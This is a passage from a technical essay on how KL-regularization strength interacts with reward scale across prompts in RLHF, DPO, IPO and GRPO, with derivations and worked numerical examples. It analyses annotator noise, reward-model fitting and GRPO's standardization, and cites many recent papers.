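At β = 1 the approximation is roughly the right size. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.5, it is off by a factor of almost three in the direction that Bae and colleagues use, and by a factor of 18 in the direction of the penalty. It also ranks the prompts wrongly. Their measure is largest at p ≈ 0.42 when β = 1 and at p ≈ 0.10 when β = 0.1. The penalty's KL divergence is largest at p ≈ 0.34 when β = 1 and at p ≈ 0.0004 when β = 0.1. So when β is small, the policy moves furthest on prompts that the reference policy hardly ever solves.

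Bae and colleagues are right that the optimal policy is the reference policy when p is 0 or 1, because all rewards are then equal. They also correctly derive KL(π_ref ‖ π*) = K_x(1/β) for any reward distribution, which gives σ_x²/(2β²) for Gaussian rewards. That value is exact, and the KL divergence is the same in both directions because the rewards under both policies are Gaussian with equal variance.

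The filtering method doesn't depend on the bound either. In experiments on math problems, training a 3-billion-parameter model only on prompts with success rates between 0.3 and 0.7 raised its average benchmark score from 26.3% without filtering to 30.1%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 39.6% to 41.8%. Removing only the prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong raised the smaller model's average to 27.3%. The differences are modest, and one of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems. These results support filtering by difficulty but can't confirm that the variance formula explains why it helps.

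### A penalty, an average budget or a budget for each prompt

A developer can set a KL budget, a limit on how far the policy may move, instead of choosing a penalty. The limit can apply to the average over prompts or to each prompt separately, and the two choices lead to very different policies.

Mroueh shows that the solution for a budget on the average KL divergence is the usual exponential tilt, with a single coefficient for all prompts, set so that the average KL divergence equals the budget. Any fixed β therefore corresponds to some average budget, and fixing β gives the same family of policies as fixing the average budget.

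A single coefficient is optimal here because it equalizes the reward that each prompt gains per nat of additional KL divergence. If t = 1/β increases by a small amount dt, the mean reward on prompt x rises by K_x″(t) dt and the KL divergence rises by t K_x″(t) dt. The ratio of reward to divergence is 1/t = β, so at the optimum another small step yields β units of reward per nat, whatever the distribution of rewards. If this rate were higher on one prompt than on another, shifting some of the KL budget to the first would raise the total reward. With one β for all prompts, no such shift can help.

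A budget of ε nats for each prompt works differently, because every prompt gets its own coefficient. In the Gaussian case, setting σ_x²/(2β_x²) equal to ε gives

β_x = σ_x / √(2ε)

The coefficient β_x is proportional to the spread of rewards on the prompt, so multiplying all those rewards by a factor multiplies β_x by the same factor and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Scaling β_x with the rewards also removes the dependence on scale for other distributions, although the formula for β_x changes.

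Setting β = 1 for the Gaussian prompts with spreads of 0.5 and 2 gives an average KL divergence of 1.0625 nats. The table compares this with giving each prompt a budget of 1.0625 nats.

| | β, spread 0.5 | β, spread 2 | KL, spread 0.5 | KL, spread 2 | Gain, spread 0.5 | Gain, spread 2 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One β, or an average budget of 1.0625 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
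| 1.0625 nats on each prompt | 0.34 | 1.37 | 1.0625 | 1.0625 | 0.73 | 2.92 | 3.64 |

Giving the two prompts equal KL budgets lowers the total gain by about 14%. The last step then yields 1.37 units per nat on the wide-spread prompt but only 0.34 on the narrow-spread prompt, so moving part of the budget back to the wide-spread prompt would raise the total gain. The single β puts 94% of the KL divergence on the wide-spread prompt.

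This comparison assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same on both prompts. Suppose we measure each gain in multiples of the prompt's own reward spread. The single β then gives gains of 0.5 and 2, totaling 2.5, while equal budgets give 1.46 on each prompt, totaling 2.92. Equal budgets are now better because they equalize the marginal gain per nat in this unit.

On prompts A and B, where rewards take two values, a budget of 1.0625 nats per prompt raises the probability of the better response from 0.1 to about 0.71, even though the reward gap is 1 on A and 4 on B. The required coefficients are about 0.32 on A and 1.29 on B. The Gaussian formula would set β_x to 0.21 on A and 0.82 on B, and both prompts would then move 1.92 nats, almost twice the budget. To hold a prompt to its budget, a developer therefore has to use the exact formula or measure the divergence, since the standard deviation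 alone gives the wrong coefficient.

On some prompts, the KL limit has no effect. When the reference policy's success rate is above about 0.35, a policy can always be correct while staying less than 1.0625 nats from the reference. Maximizing the reward under the limit then amounts to setting β to zero on that prompt, which again risks the network settling on a few correct answers.

### Why adjusting one global β is not enough

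In reinforcement learning for simulated robots, the state of the environment takes the place of the prompt, and the possible actions take the place of responses. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) remarks that the reward and the KL term are on an arbitrary relative scale, which makes the coefficient hard to choose. It replaces the penalty with a limit ε on the KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over states, and finds the coefficient η by minimizing

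g(η) = η ε + η E_s[ log E_a exp(Q(s, a)/η) ]

where s is a state, a is an action drawn from the current policy and Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking it. Multiplying every Q by 10 makes the best η ten times larger and leaves the policy as it was. *SPO* (2024), a later algorithm that uses the same method, reports that choosing a KL limit is in practice less sensitive to reward scale than choosing a penalty coefficient.

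The experiments in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* support this for differences between tasks. The algorithm learned stably on 18 control tasks with the same settings. A variant that replaced the automatic KL limit with a hand-set entropy bonus did well only when its coefficient suited the task. But within a task, all states share one η, so the policy still moves further in states where the action values differ more.

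The controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to adjust β has the same limitation. Its target was 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Lambert traces the idea to an early version of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, which doubled or halved its coefficient to stay near a target. If training reaches the optimum for each β, the controller settles at the solution for an average KL budget. In the Gaussian case with a target of Δ nats, this is

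β = √( E_x[σ_x²] / (2Δ) )

If the rewards on all prompts are multiplied by a common factor, the controller multiplies β by the same factor, which fully corrects for the overall scale. It doesn't correct for differences between prompts. The KL divergence on prompt x is Δ σ_x²/E_x[σ_x²], so the ratio between two prompts doesn't depend on β or the target Δ. For two prompts with spreads of 0.5 and 2 and a target of 10 nats, the KL divergences are about 1.2 and 18.8 nats.

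A controller also makes the regularization on each prompt depend on the rewards of the other prompts. Suppose the rewards on the wide-spread prompt double, so that their spread becomes 4, while the target stays at 1.0625 nats. The controller raises β from 1 to about 1.96. The KL divergence on the wide-spread prompt is then 2.09 nats, hardly more than before, but on the narrow-spread prompt it falls from 0.125 to 0.033 nats, even though that prompt's rewards haven't changed. With β fixed at 1, the KL divergence would have stayed at 0.125 nats on the narrow-spread prompt and risen to 8 nats on the wide-spread one.

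Real runs may also fall short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, the log-odds a classifier gave to a text being positive. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting them by exp(r/β). After 2 million training samples, the trained policies still had clearly lower reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate required too many samples to be practical.

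Haarnoja and colleagues had shown that soft actor-critic is sensitive to reward scale, and the algorithm later gained an automatic temperature of the same kind. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) sets a minimum for the policy's average entropy and treats the temperature α as the multiplier for that constraint. When the entropy is below this minimum, α rises and makes the policy more random, and when it is above, α falls. *Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) points out that the published formula for this update omits the average over states, although the code includes it.

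*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* deliberately lets the policy's entropy differ between states. It calls a fixed entropy a poor solution because the policy should explore more where the best action is uncertain and be more deterministic where good and bad actions are clearly distinct. The same reasoning supports letting a language model move further from the reference on prompts with a large reward spread, provided the spread reflects a real difference in quality.

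## What makes the reward spread differ between prompts

A wide reward spread justifies moving the policy far from the reference only if the move would make the responses better. At least four things can make the spread differ between prompts. The responses to one prompt may really differ more in quality than the responses to another. Annotators may agree more, or make fewer mistakes, on some prompts than on others. Reward-model training can stretch the gaps between rewards on some prompts and compress them on others. And the reference model may answer one prompt in many different ways and another in nearly the same words every time.

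### Utility and noise in one number

Comparisons leave the offset on each prompt undetermined. They do determine the scale, provided that annotators are equally noisy on every prompt. To see what happens otherwise, let u be the true utility of a response, in a unit common to all prompts, and suppose that annotators choose according to

P(a preferred to b) = σ(s_x Δu)

where Δu is the utility gap and s_x measures how reliably choices on prompt x follow utility. The Bradley–Terry model has no s_x, so a reward model that fits these choices learns s_x u plus an offset. The reliability of the annotators has become a scale factor, and the effective coefficient in units of utility is β/s_x.

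If the better response is better by one unit on each of two prompts, but s_x is 0.5 on the first and 3 on the second, annotators pick the better response 62% of the time on the first and 95% on the second. The fitted reward gaps are 0.5 and 3. If β is 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, the optimal policy gives the better response probability 0.62 on the first prompt and 0.95 on the second. The effective KL coefficients are 2 and 0.33, even though the same improvement was available on both prompts.

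Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) write the noise scale on each prompt as 1/s_x in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They note that comparisons alone aren't enough to tell a large utility gap with noisy annotators from a small gap with careful annotators.

The noise can vary between prompts because annotators differ. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats an annotator's commitment as a multiplier on the reward gap, equal to 1 for the standard model and 0 for someone who labels at random. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets the noise depend on the annotator's context. If less careful people label most of the prompts on some topic, the rewards on that topic shrink. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward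 Hacking* (2025) calculates that doubling the noise lowers an annotator's accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. The fitted gap then falls from 2.2 to 1.1, which doubles the effective KL coefficient.

How developers ask people for their preferences also matters. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tried to change how people turn a given reward function into preferences. Training people to follow a particular rule worked well, and rewording the question worked in some settings. Participants compared sequences of moves by a simulated vehicle, so the result applies to chatbot answers only by analogy.

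Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response doesn't separate utility from noise either. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset with preference strengths from 1 to 3, Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator at a time and looked at pairs where all the others agreed. When the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, the remaining annotator sided with them 96.4% of the time. At higher strengths, the remaining annotator did so in all 3,929 votes. Strong preferences are evidently more reproducible, but that could be because the utility gaps are larger or because the noise is smaller.

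There is also too little data to estimate the noise on each prompt separately, since 22,112 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 training prompts have only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues instead train a small network to predict a noise scale from features of the prompt, and use it in a variant of DPO. With a reward model as judge, their best 8-billion-parameter policy beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test prompts, while the same method with a constant scale beat it on 56.6%. The learned scale seems useful, but it may not measure annotator noise. They prove that a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger fitted scale even if nothing else differs, which is why the best version normalizes for length. They also show that the fit can favor different scales for two prompts with identical data.

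Absolute judgments could supply the missing unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) models the utility of each response as a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, and adds two yes-or-no labels per response for whether it clears a low threshold and whether it clears a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response clears the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, each threshold is one standard deviation from the mean, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. With 98% and 2% instead, the standard deviation would be about 0.5. In the experiments, however, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, and a reward model that learned from comparisons may have the same problem with its own unit.

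### When every annotator agrees

The Bradley–Terry reward gap between two responses is the log-odds that annotators prefer one to the other, so it has no upper limit. Raising agreement from 95% to 99% widens the gap as much as raising it from 50% to 84%. At 100% agreement, no finite gap fits. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the optimal policy then never gives the losing response, whatever the value of the KL coefficient β.

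Unanimity is also easy to get by chance. With one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. With three, a response that 80% of annotators would prefer still gets all three labels about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

In practice, the gap stays finite because the reward model doesn't fit the data completely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models underfit such data, and they think much of RLHF's regularization comes from this unintended effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it doesn't get this benefit. But underfitting also makes the scale of the rewards depend on how developers train the reward model. Suppose the reward model minimizes −log σ(Δ) + (λ/2)Δ² on a pair with unanimous labels, where Δ is the gap and λ sets the strength of the model's own regularization. The gap is 1.6 if λ is 0.1 and 3.4 if λ is 0.01. A network probably also fits common kinds of prompt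 more closely than rare ones, which would make the reward scale differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to the answers.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the log-odds with a probability. The reward of a response is the probability that annotators prefer it to a response from a fixed comparison policy μ, so it always lies between 0 and 1. The KL penalty is unchanged. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under both μ and the reference policy, and annotators always prefer the same one. The rewards are 0.75 and 0.25, because comparing a response with itself counts as 0.5, and the optimal policy gives the preferred response probability σ(0.5/β). This is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, whereas DPO gives 1 in both cases.

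If a share p of annotators prefer the better response, the IPO reward gap between the two responses is p − 0.5. The policy still moves further where annotators agree more, but the shift is limited because the gap can't exceed 0.5. In training, IPO pushes the log-odds between the preferred and the rejected response to exceed the reference's by 1/(2β). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that this margin is the same for every pair. If a pair has conflicting labels, they average out to a smaller shift. If each pair has only one label, IPO aims for the same shift on every pair, unless the network generalizes across similar prompts and so averages their labels.

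*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticizes IPO because its loss controls only the ratio between two responses, so both can drift far from their reference probabilities together. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies how IPO's optimum depends on the comparison policy μ. For instance, if a third response that always loses to the other two makes up half of μ, the gap between the top two under unanimous labels falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues experimented only on toy problems with three or four actions. When one action won all its comparisons, DPO ended up always choosing it at every β, while IPO stayed near the reference when β was large.

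### Losses that flatten or exaggerate the gaps

Reward-model training can also erase real differences in scale. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) documents that, late in training, ranking losses can lead a reward model to the same distribution of rewards on every prompt. Suppose each prompt has three ranked responses, rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the loss on each pair is the Bradley–Terry loss. A flexible enough model gives the best response 1 and the worst 0, and by symmetry the middle one gets 0.5, whatever the prompt. A request for a short story may have three good responses of slightly different merit, while a question about a capital city has one right answer and two wrong ones. Both end up with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and with a spread of 0.41 if the responses are equally likely.

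The paper's remedy is to choose the loss according to the prompt. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, object that developers would have to know in advance which questions are open-ended, and that some questions are partly open-ended. They let training choose a scaling factor τ for each pair instead, with the loss

−τ log σ((r_w − r_l)/τ) + ρτ

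where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the preferred and the rejected response, ρ is a constant and τ must stay between two bounds. At the optimum the reward gap is τ times the Bradley–Terry gap. The factor τ takes its lower bound when annotators are closely divided and its upper bound when they mostly agree. With bounds of 0.1 and 5 and ρ = −0.5, the switch comes at about 80% agreement.

The table shows each method's target reward gap for a pair of responses. The number in brackets is the optimal probability of the better response when β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability.

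| Annotators preferring the better response | Bradley–Terry | IPO | Adaptive scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.5 (0.62) | 0.12 (0.53) | 0.05 (0.51) |
| 95% | 3 (0.95) | 0.45 (0.61) | 15 (above 0.999) |
| 100% | unlimited (1) | 0.5 (0.62) | unlimited (1) |

As annotator agreement rises from 62% to 95%, the reward gap grows sixfold under Bradley–Terry, less than fourfold under IPO, and 300-fold under adaptive scaling, even though all three start from the same annotators' choices.

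Hong and colleagues report that exaggerating the differences improved results. In simulated robot control, with labels computed from the true reward, the best return rose from 2,918 to 3,177 on a four-legged walking task and from 1,325 to 1,692 on a hopping task. The reward models' accuracy in predicting preferences hardly changed, so the gain seems to come from the sizes of the reward gaps rather than better ordering. With Claude 2 as judge, the DPO version of the method had a higher win rate than DPO and IPO on summarization and dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter model. The learned factors rose with the true reward difference in the walking task and with annotators' confidence scores in summarization.

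This is probably the best experimental support for giving clearer pairs larger gaps. But the robot tasks had no human annotators whose noise could vary, so preference strength was defined by utility. The method also relies on what the reward model has already learned. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to τ to zero shows that, within its bounds, τ is proportional to the size of the model's current gap, even if the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

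### How varied the responses are

The reward spread is wider when the reference model's responses are more varied, even if the reward for each response stays the same. If the reward gap between two responses is 4, the spread is 2 when the reference model gives them equal probability and 0.4 when it gives the better one only 1% of the time. The optimal policy raises the log-odds of the better response by 4/β in both cases, so the effective coefficient is the same. With correctness rewards, all differences in spread come from how often the reference model answers correctly.

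Guo, Li and colleagues measured how much preference variance, a quantity related to reward spread, differs between prompts (*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, 2025). They sampled five responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored them with a reward model, and converted the reward difference of each pair into a Bradley–Terry probability. Preference variance is the variance of these probabilities, which can't exceed 0.25. It ranged from near 0 to that maximum on prompts from Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user conversations, and from UltraFeedback, a large training dataset. Their low-variance example is "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets much the same answer every time, and their high-variance example is a request for help hacking a computer, where responses range from compliance to refusal.

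Preference variance is about σ_x²/8 when reward differences are small, but it barely changes with scale once they are large, because a pair with a reward gap of 10 and a pair with a gap of 100 both have a preference probability close to 1. Reward spread must therefore vary more than the published range suggests. We also can't tell from these measurements where the variation comes from. The rewards come from a fitted model, so annotator noise and fitting artefacts may contribute as well as the variety of the responses.

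High-variance prompts were more useful for training. A Llama model trained with DPO on the half of UltraFeedback with the highest preference variance had a length-corrected win rate of 36.2% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, against 34.9% for a random half. For Chatbot Arena, the figures were 36.2% and 33.6%. With UltraFeedback's original GPT-4 labels, training on the top tenth of prompts by preference variance gave 34.3%, against 32.5% for the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues also compared preference variance with choosing prompts by their largest reward gap, which has no upper limit. Preference variance did better in all six comparisons, though only by 0.4 to 2.1 points. These results suggest that the spread carries some information about which prompts to learn from, but they don't establish how far the policy should move on them.

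### The case for leaving the spread alone

Someone who wants to keep one β and unmodified rewards could argue as follows.

1. A reward gap records how much is at stake between two answers, or how confident people are about which is better.
2. A unit of reward means the same on every prompt.
3. Each nat of KL divergence is equally undesirable on every prompt, so the policy should move further where it gains more.
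4. The rewards are accurate for the responses that the trained policy will give.

If all this is true, a single β is right, because it equalizes the marginal reward per nat across prompts. Multiplying the rewards on some prompts would only discard information. The argument's weak points are its assumptions that the rewards share a common unit and are accurate, and the "or" in its first premise, since a prompt can have high stakes and low confidence, or the reverse.

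A trivial prompt can have a large reward gap if annotators nearly all agree. Suppose a user asks for the days of the week, and half of the reference model's answers contain a stray comma. If 99% of annotators prefer the clean answer, the reward gap is 4.6, larger than on most questions that matter. At β = 1 the policy gives the clean answer 99% of the time and moves 0.64 nats from the reference model. This is defensible if β is fixed and the prompts don't compete, because the clean answer is better and the move can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats however large the gap becomes. But under a KL budget for the average over prompts, removing the comma uses up divergence that a more important prompt could have had, and a network with shared parameters may have a similar trade-off. The limit on the move also rises to 6.9 nats if the reference model gives a clean answer only one time in a thousand.

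Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and only one of the two usual answers warns of a dangerous interaction. The annotators aren't doctors, and 55% prefer the warning. The reward gap is 0.2, so at β = 1 the policy goes from giving the warning 50% of the time to 55%. The defender's reply is stronger here, because annotators this divided give little reason for a large change, and a larger scale factor would have moved the policy just as far toward the dangerous answer if 55% had preferred it. The remedy is to have doctors compare the answers. If annotators are divided because they want different things, it seems right for the policy to keep giving both answers.

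Accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the gap records stakes. The reply also treats agreement as strength of evidence, but the Bradley–Terry gap measures the share of annotators who agree, however few they are. If 550 out of 1,000 annotators prefer the warning, the gap is only 0.2, even though coin flips would produce a majority that large in its favor less than once in a thousand times. If three out of three prefer it, the gap is unbounded, even though coin flips would produce that result one time in eight.

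A reward model that assigns a large gap in error is the hardest case for the defender. On prompt B of the earlier example, a gap of 4 raised the probability of one response from 0.1 to 0.86. If that response scores higher only because of an error, the large scale makes the error more harmful, since half the gap would have raised the probability to only 0.45. *Whether or Where?* (2026) analyzes a related problem in best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. When the size of the error depends on the true quality of the response, selection with a very large N picks responses from the quality level where errors vary most, which can be worse than choosing at random.

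The KL-regularized optimum has the same weakness. Suppose a response's score is its true reward r plus a Gaussian error with variance v. Averaging exp(score/β) over the errors gives exp(r/β + v/(2β²)), so a larger error variance raises the average weight just as a higher true reward would. Suppose careful answers have a true reward of 1 and no error, and careless ones have a true reward of 0 and an error variance of 1. At β = 0.5 the two kinds get equal weight. Doubling all the scores, or halving β, gives the careless answers about 55 times the weight of the careful ones.

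No scale factor can repair a wrong ordering of responses. Larger gaps may order responses correctly more often than small ones, and the HelpSteer3 figures suggest that this holds for human labels. But the annotators judged responses that existing models had written, and a policy that moves far from the reference to pursue a large gap will produce responses that no annotator has seen.

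## Dividing by the standard deviation within a prompt

If annotator noise and the way reward models fit their data cause part of the difference in reward spread between prompts, a developer may want to remove that part. The simplest way is to rescale the rewards on each prompt to a standard deviation of 1. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train reasoning models, does this at every step. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model, mainly to avoid training a second network that predicts the reward.

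### What GRPO computes

For each prompt, GRPO samples G responses from the current policy, often 8 or 16, and scores them. It then standardizes each reward within the group. The result is called the advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Scoring correct answers 10 instead of 1 would give the same advantages, and so would adding 100 to every score. If all eight rewards are equal, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero in this case. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) includes this constant in its formula.

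Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and subtracts β times a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. GRPO doesn't divide the penalty by anything. For a large group, the objective on one prompt is therefore the mean reward divided by σ, minus β times the penalty D, plus a constant. Multiplying by σ gives

E[r] − βσ D

so dividing the rewards by σ has the same effect as multiplying the KL coefficient by σ. In the notation used earlier, c_x is 1/σ and the effective coefficient in raw reward units is βσ.

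This holds only if the penalty stays outside the division. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the KL term from the reward. Standardizing the result would divide both terms by the same number and leave their ratio unchanged, so a prompt with rewards four times as large would again have a quarter of the effective coefficient. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that adding the KL term before the division leads to a different objective than adding it after. They recommend adding it after, and report that training collapsed when they put it in the reward first.

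### A penalty that acts like the other KL divergence

GRPO's penalty for a sampled response y is

D(y) = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − log( π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) ) − 1

The penalty's average over responses from π is the usual divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref). But a training step uses the penalty's gradient, and GRPO computes that gradient as if the sampled responses were fixed. This ignores that changing the policy also changes which responses are sampled.

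*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) compares the gradient of the true KL divergence, which weights each response by log(π/π_ref), with GRPO's penalty, which weights it by 1 − π_ref/π. The two weights are nearly equal when π is close to π_ref and very different elsewhere. If training raises a response's probability from 0.1 to 0.9987, the true KL weight is 2.30 and GRPO's is 0.90, and GRPO's can never exceed 1. If training lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.0013, the true KL weight is −6.5 and GRPO's is about −690. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to stop a response from becoming common, but it strongly resists training that nearly eliminates a response the reference policy often gives.

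Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that 1 − π_ref/π is the weight for the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which they, like Bae and colleagues, call the reverse KL. They then look for stationary policies, which GRPO leaves unchanged once they generate their own training samples. The advantage A(y) and the penalty's weight β(1 − π_ref/π) both average to zero over the policy's responses, so at a stationary policy they must be equal for every response the policy gives:

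π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) / (1 − z(y)), where z(y) = A(y)/β

For large groups, A(y) is (r(x, y) − m(π))/σ(π), where m(π) and σ(π) are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under the current policy. So

z(y) = (r(x, y) − m(π)) / (βσ(π))

The factor 1/(1 − z) replaces the exponential in the standard formula. It has the same form as the forward-KL optimum discussed earlier, and it goes to infinity as z approaches 1, so no response can have a reward more than β standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.04, the policy must give one of its best responses nearly every time to keep the mean reward within 0.04 standard deviations of the highest reward.

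The derivation leaves out clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one batch of samples can change the policy. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that clipping doesn't change which policies are stationary for the reward part of the update. The derivation also treats a whole response as one choice, but real implementations apply the KL penalty token by token. Yao and colleagues show that this ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones.

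### A coefficient that changes during training

Vojnovic and Yun interpret βσ(π) as the effective regularization constant. They note that σ(π) shrinks as the policy concentrates on one response, which weakens the penalty relative to the reward. Unlike the spread σ_x in earlier sections, which was a fixed property of the reference policy, σ(π) changes with every training step.

On prompts A and B from the running example, with β = 1, GRPO's penalty and no division, the better response ends at probability 0.32 on A and 0.78 on B. With division in large groups, it ends at 0.59 on both, because division removes the fourfold difference in scale. The effective coefficients in raw units are then about 0.49 on A and 1.97 on B.

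Practical values of β are much smaller. Vojnovic and Yun give 0.04 as the default in TRL, Hugging Face's reinforcement learning library. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) still used that value in a GRPO baseline, although its penalty is toward the policy that generated the samples. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the reference policy succeeds with probability p = 0.1, and β = 0.04. Writing μ for the success rate of the stationary policy, the condition without division is

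β(μ − p) = μ(1 − μ)

which gives μ ≈ 0.964. With division, the right-hand side becomes √(μ(1 − μ)), since σ(π) is √(μ(1 − μ)) for such rewards, and μ rises to about 0.9987. Wrong answers fall from 3.6% of the total to 0.13%.

The effective coefficient doesn't fall steadily on the way there:

| Current success rate | σ(π) | Effective coefficient βσ(π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.020 |
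| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.012 |
| 0.9987 | 0.036 | 0.0014 |

The standard deviation of the reward under the current policy, σ(π), rises until half the answers are correct and then falls to about an eighth of its starting value. If GRPO always divided by the reference policy's standard deviation of 0.3, the success rate would settle at 0.989. The further increase to 0.9987 happens because σ(π) falls below 0.3 as the policy improves.

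Vojnovic and Yun also show that the stationary success rate in large groups is at least 1/(1 + β²), provided the reference policy ever succeeds. At β = 0.04, this is 0.9984, even for a prompt that the reference policy solves once in a million attempts. The bound describes where training would stop if it ran long enough with large enough groups. But a group of eight responses to such a prompt almost never includes a correct answer, so its advantages are almost always all zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that all G responses in a group receive the same reward as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate. For a group of eight, this is 43% at a success rate of 0.1 and 99.2% at 0.001.

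Yao and colleagues note that standardizing 0/1 rewards in large groups makes training maximize 2 arcsin √μ instead of the success rate μ. Raising the success rate from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to this quantity, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.64. The division does not change the KL penalty. Near perfect accuracy, GRPO's penalty rises even faster than 2 arcsin √μ, so the policy still stops short of perfect accuracy, but at a higher success rate than without the division.

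*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division as an adaptive step size that makes training take larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary little. A true step size would scale the gradients of both the reward and the penalty, which would change how fast the policy converges but not which policy it converges to. GRPO's division scales only the reward, so when β is positive it also changes the final policy.

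### Group size

When a prompt has two responses, the mean is halfway between their rewards and the standard deviation is half the difference. The response with the higher reward therefore gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, whether the difference is 0.001 or 1,000. If the rewards are equal, both advantages are zero.

Averaged over many pairs, a response's advantage is its probability of beating another response from the current policy minus its probability of losing to one. Vojnovic and Yun observe that this brings GRPO close to methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. With 0/1 rewards, a correct answer gets an advantage of 1 only if the other answer is wrong, so its average advantage is 1 − μ, while a wrong answer's is −μ. These averages equal the raw rewards minus their mean, so groups of two end at the same success rate (0.964 in the example) as large groups without division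 by the standard deviation.

Bay and Yearick derive the exact expected update from the reward for other group sizes. Setting it equal to GRPO's penalty gives 0.986 for groups of eight:

| Rewards divided by σ | Group size | Stationary success rate (p = 0.1, β = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Large | 0.964 |
| Yes | 2 | 0.964 |
| Yes | 8 | 0.986 |
| Yes | Large | 0.9987 |

The formula βσ(π) applies to large groups. In a group of eight that contains both correct and wrong answers, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so it can't shrink to 0.036. Instead, the share of groups that contain a wrong answer shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy.

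### Using the direct KL instead

Vojnovic and Yun also consider multiplying the penalty on each response by π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the samples. This accounts for the change in sampling probabilities and turns the penalty into the direct KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* proves that half the square of log(π/π_ref) also has the right gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy. Either change brings back the exponential form:

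π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(A(y)/β)

Without division by σ, the direct KL penalty gives the standard optimum from earlier sections. In the example with p = 0.1 and β = 0.04, this optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁵, which leaves about one wrong answer in eight billion. GRPO's penalty left 3.6% of answers wrong. The direct KL can't exceed ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats on this prompt, so the penalty for eliminating wrong answers lowers the objective by only 0.09. The forward KL, by contrast, grows without limit as the wrong answers disappear.

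With division by σ(π), the direct KL can have more than one stationary policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) studies repeated rounds in which training reaches the optimum for the current advantages and then computes new ones. If p is 0.1 and β is 1, the success rate goes from 0.1 to 0.76, then to 0.53 and 0.45, where it settles. The first round overshoots because it divides by the reference policy's standard deviation of 0.3, which is smaller than the standard deviation at the new success rate. A second stationary point, at about 0.97, is unstable, and a policy that starts above it moves toward 1. If β is below about 0.70, neither point exists and the policy ends up always correct.

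Mroueh adds a small constant to the variance in the denominator. This sets a lower limit on the strength of the regularization, so the effective coefficient stays above zero even when all answers are correct. The constant also guarantees that a fixed point exists, and Mroueh proves that the success rate there is higher than the reference policy's.

### Does standardization equalize the divergence?

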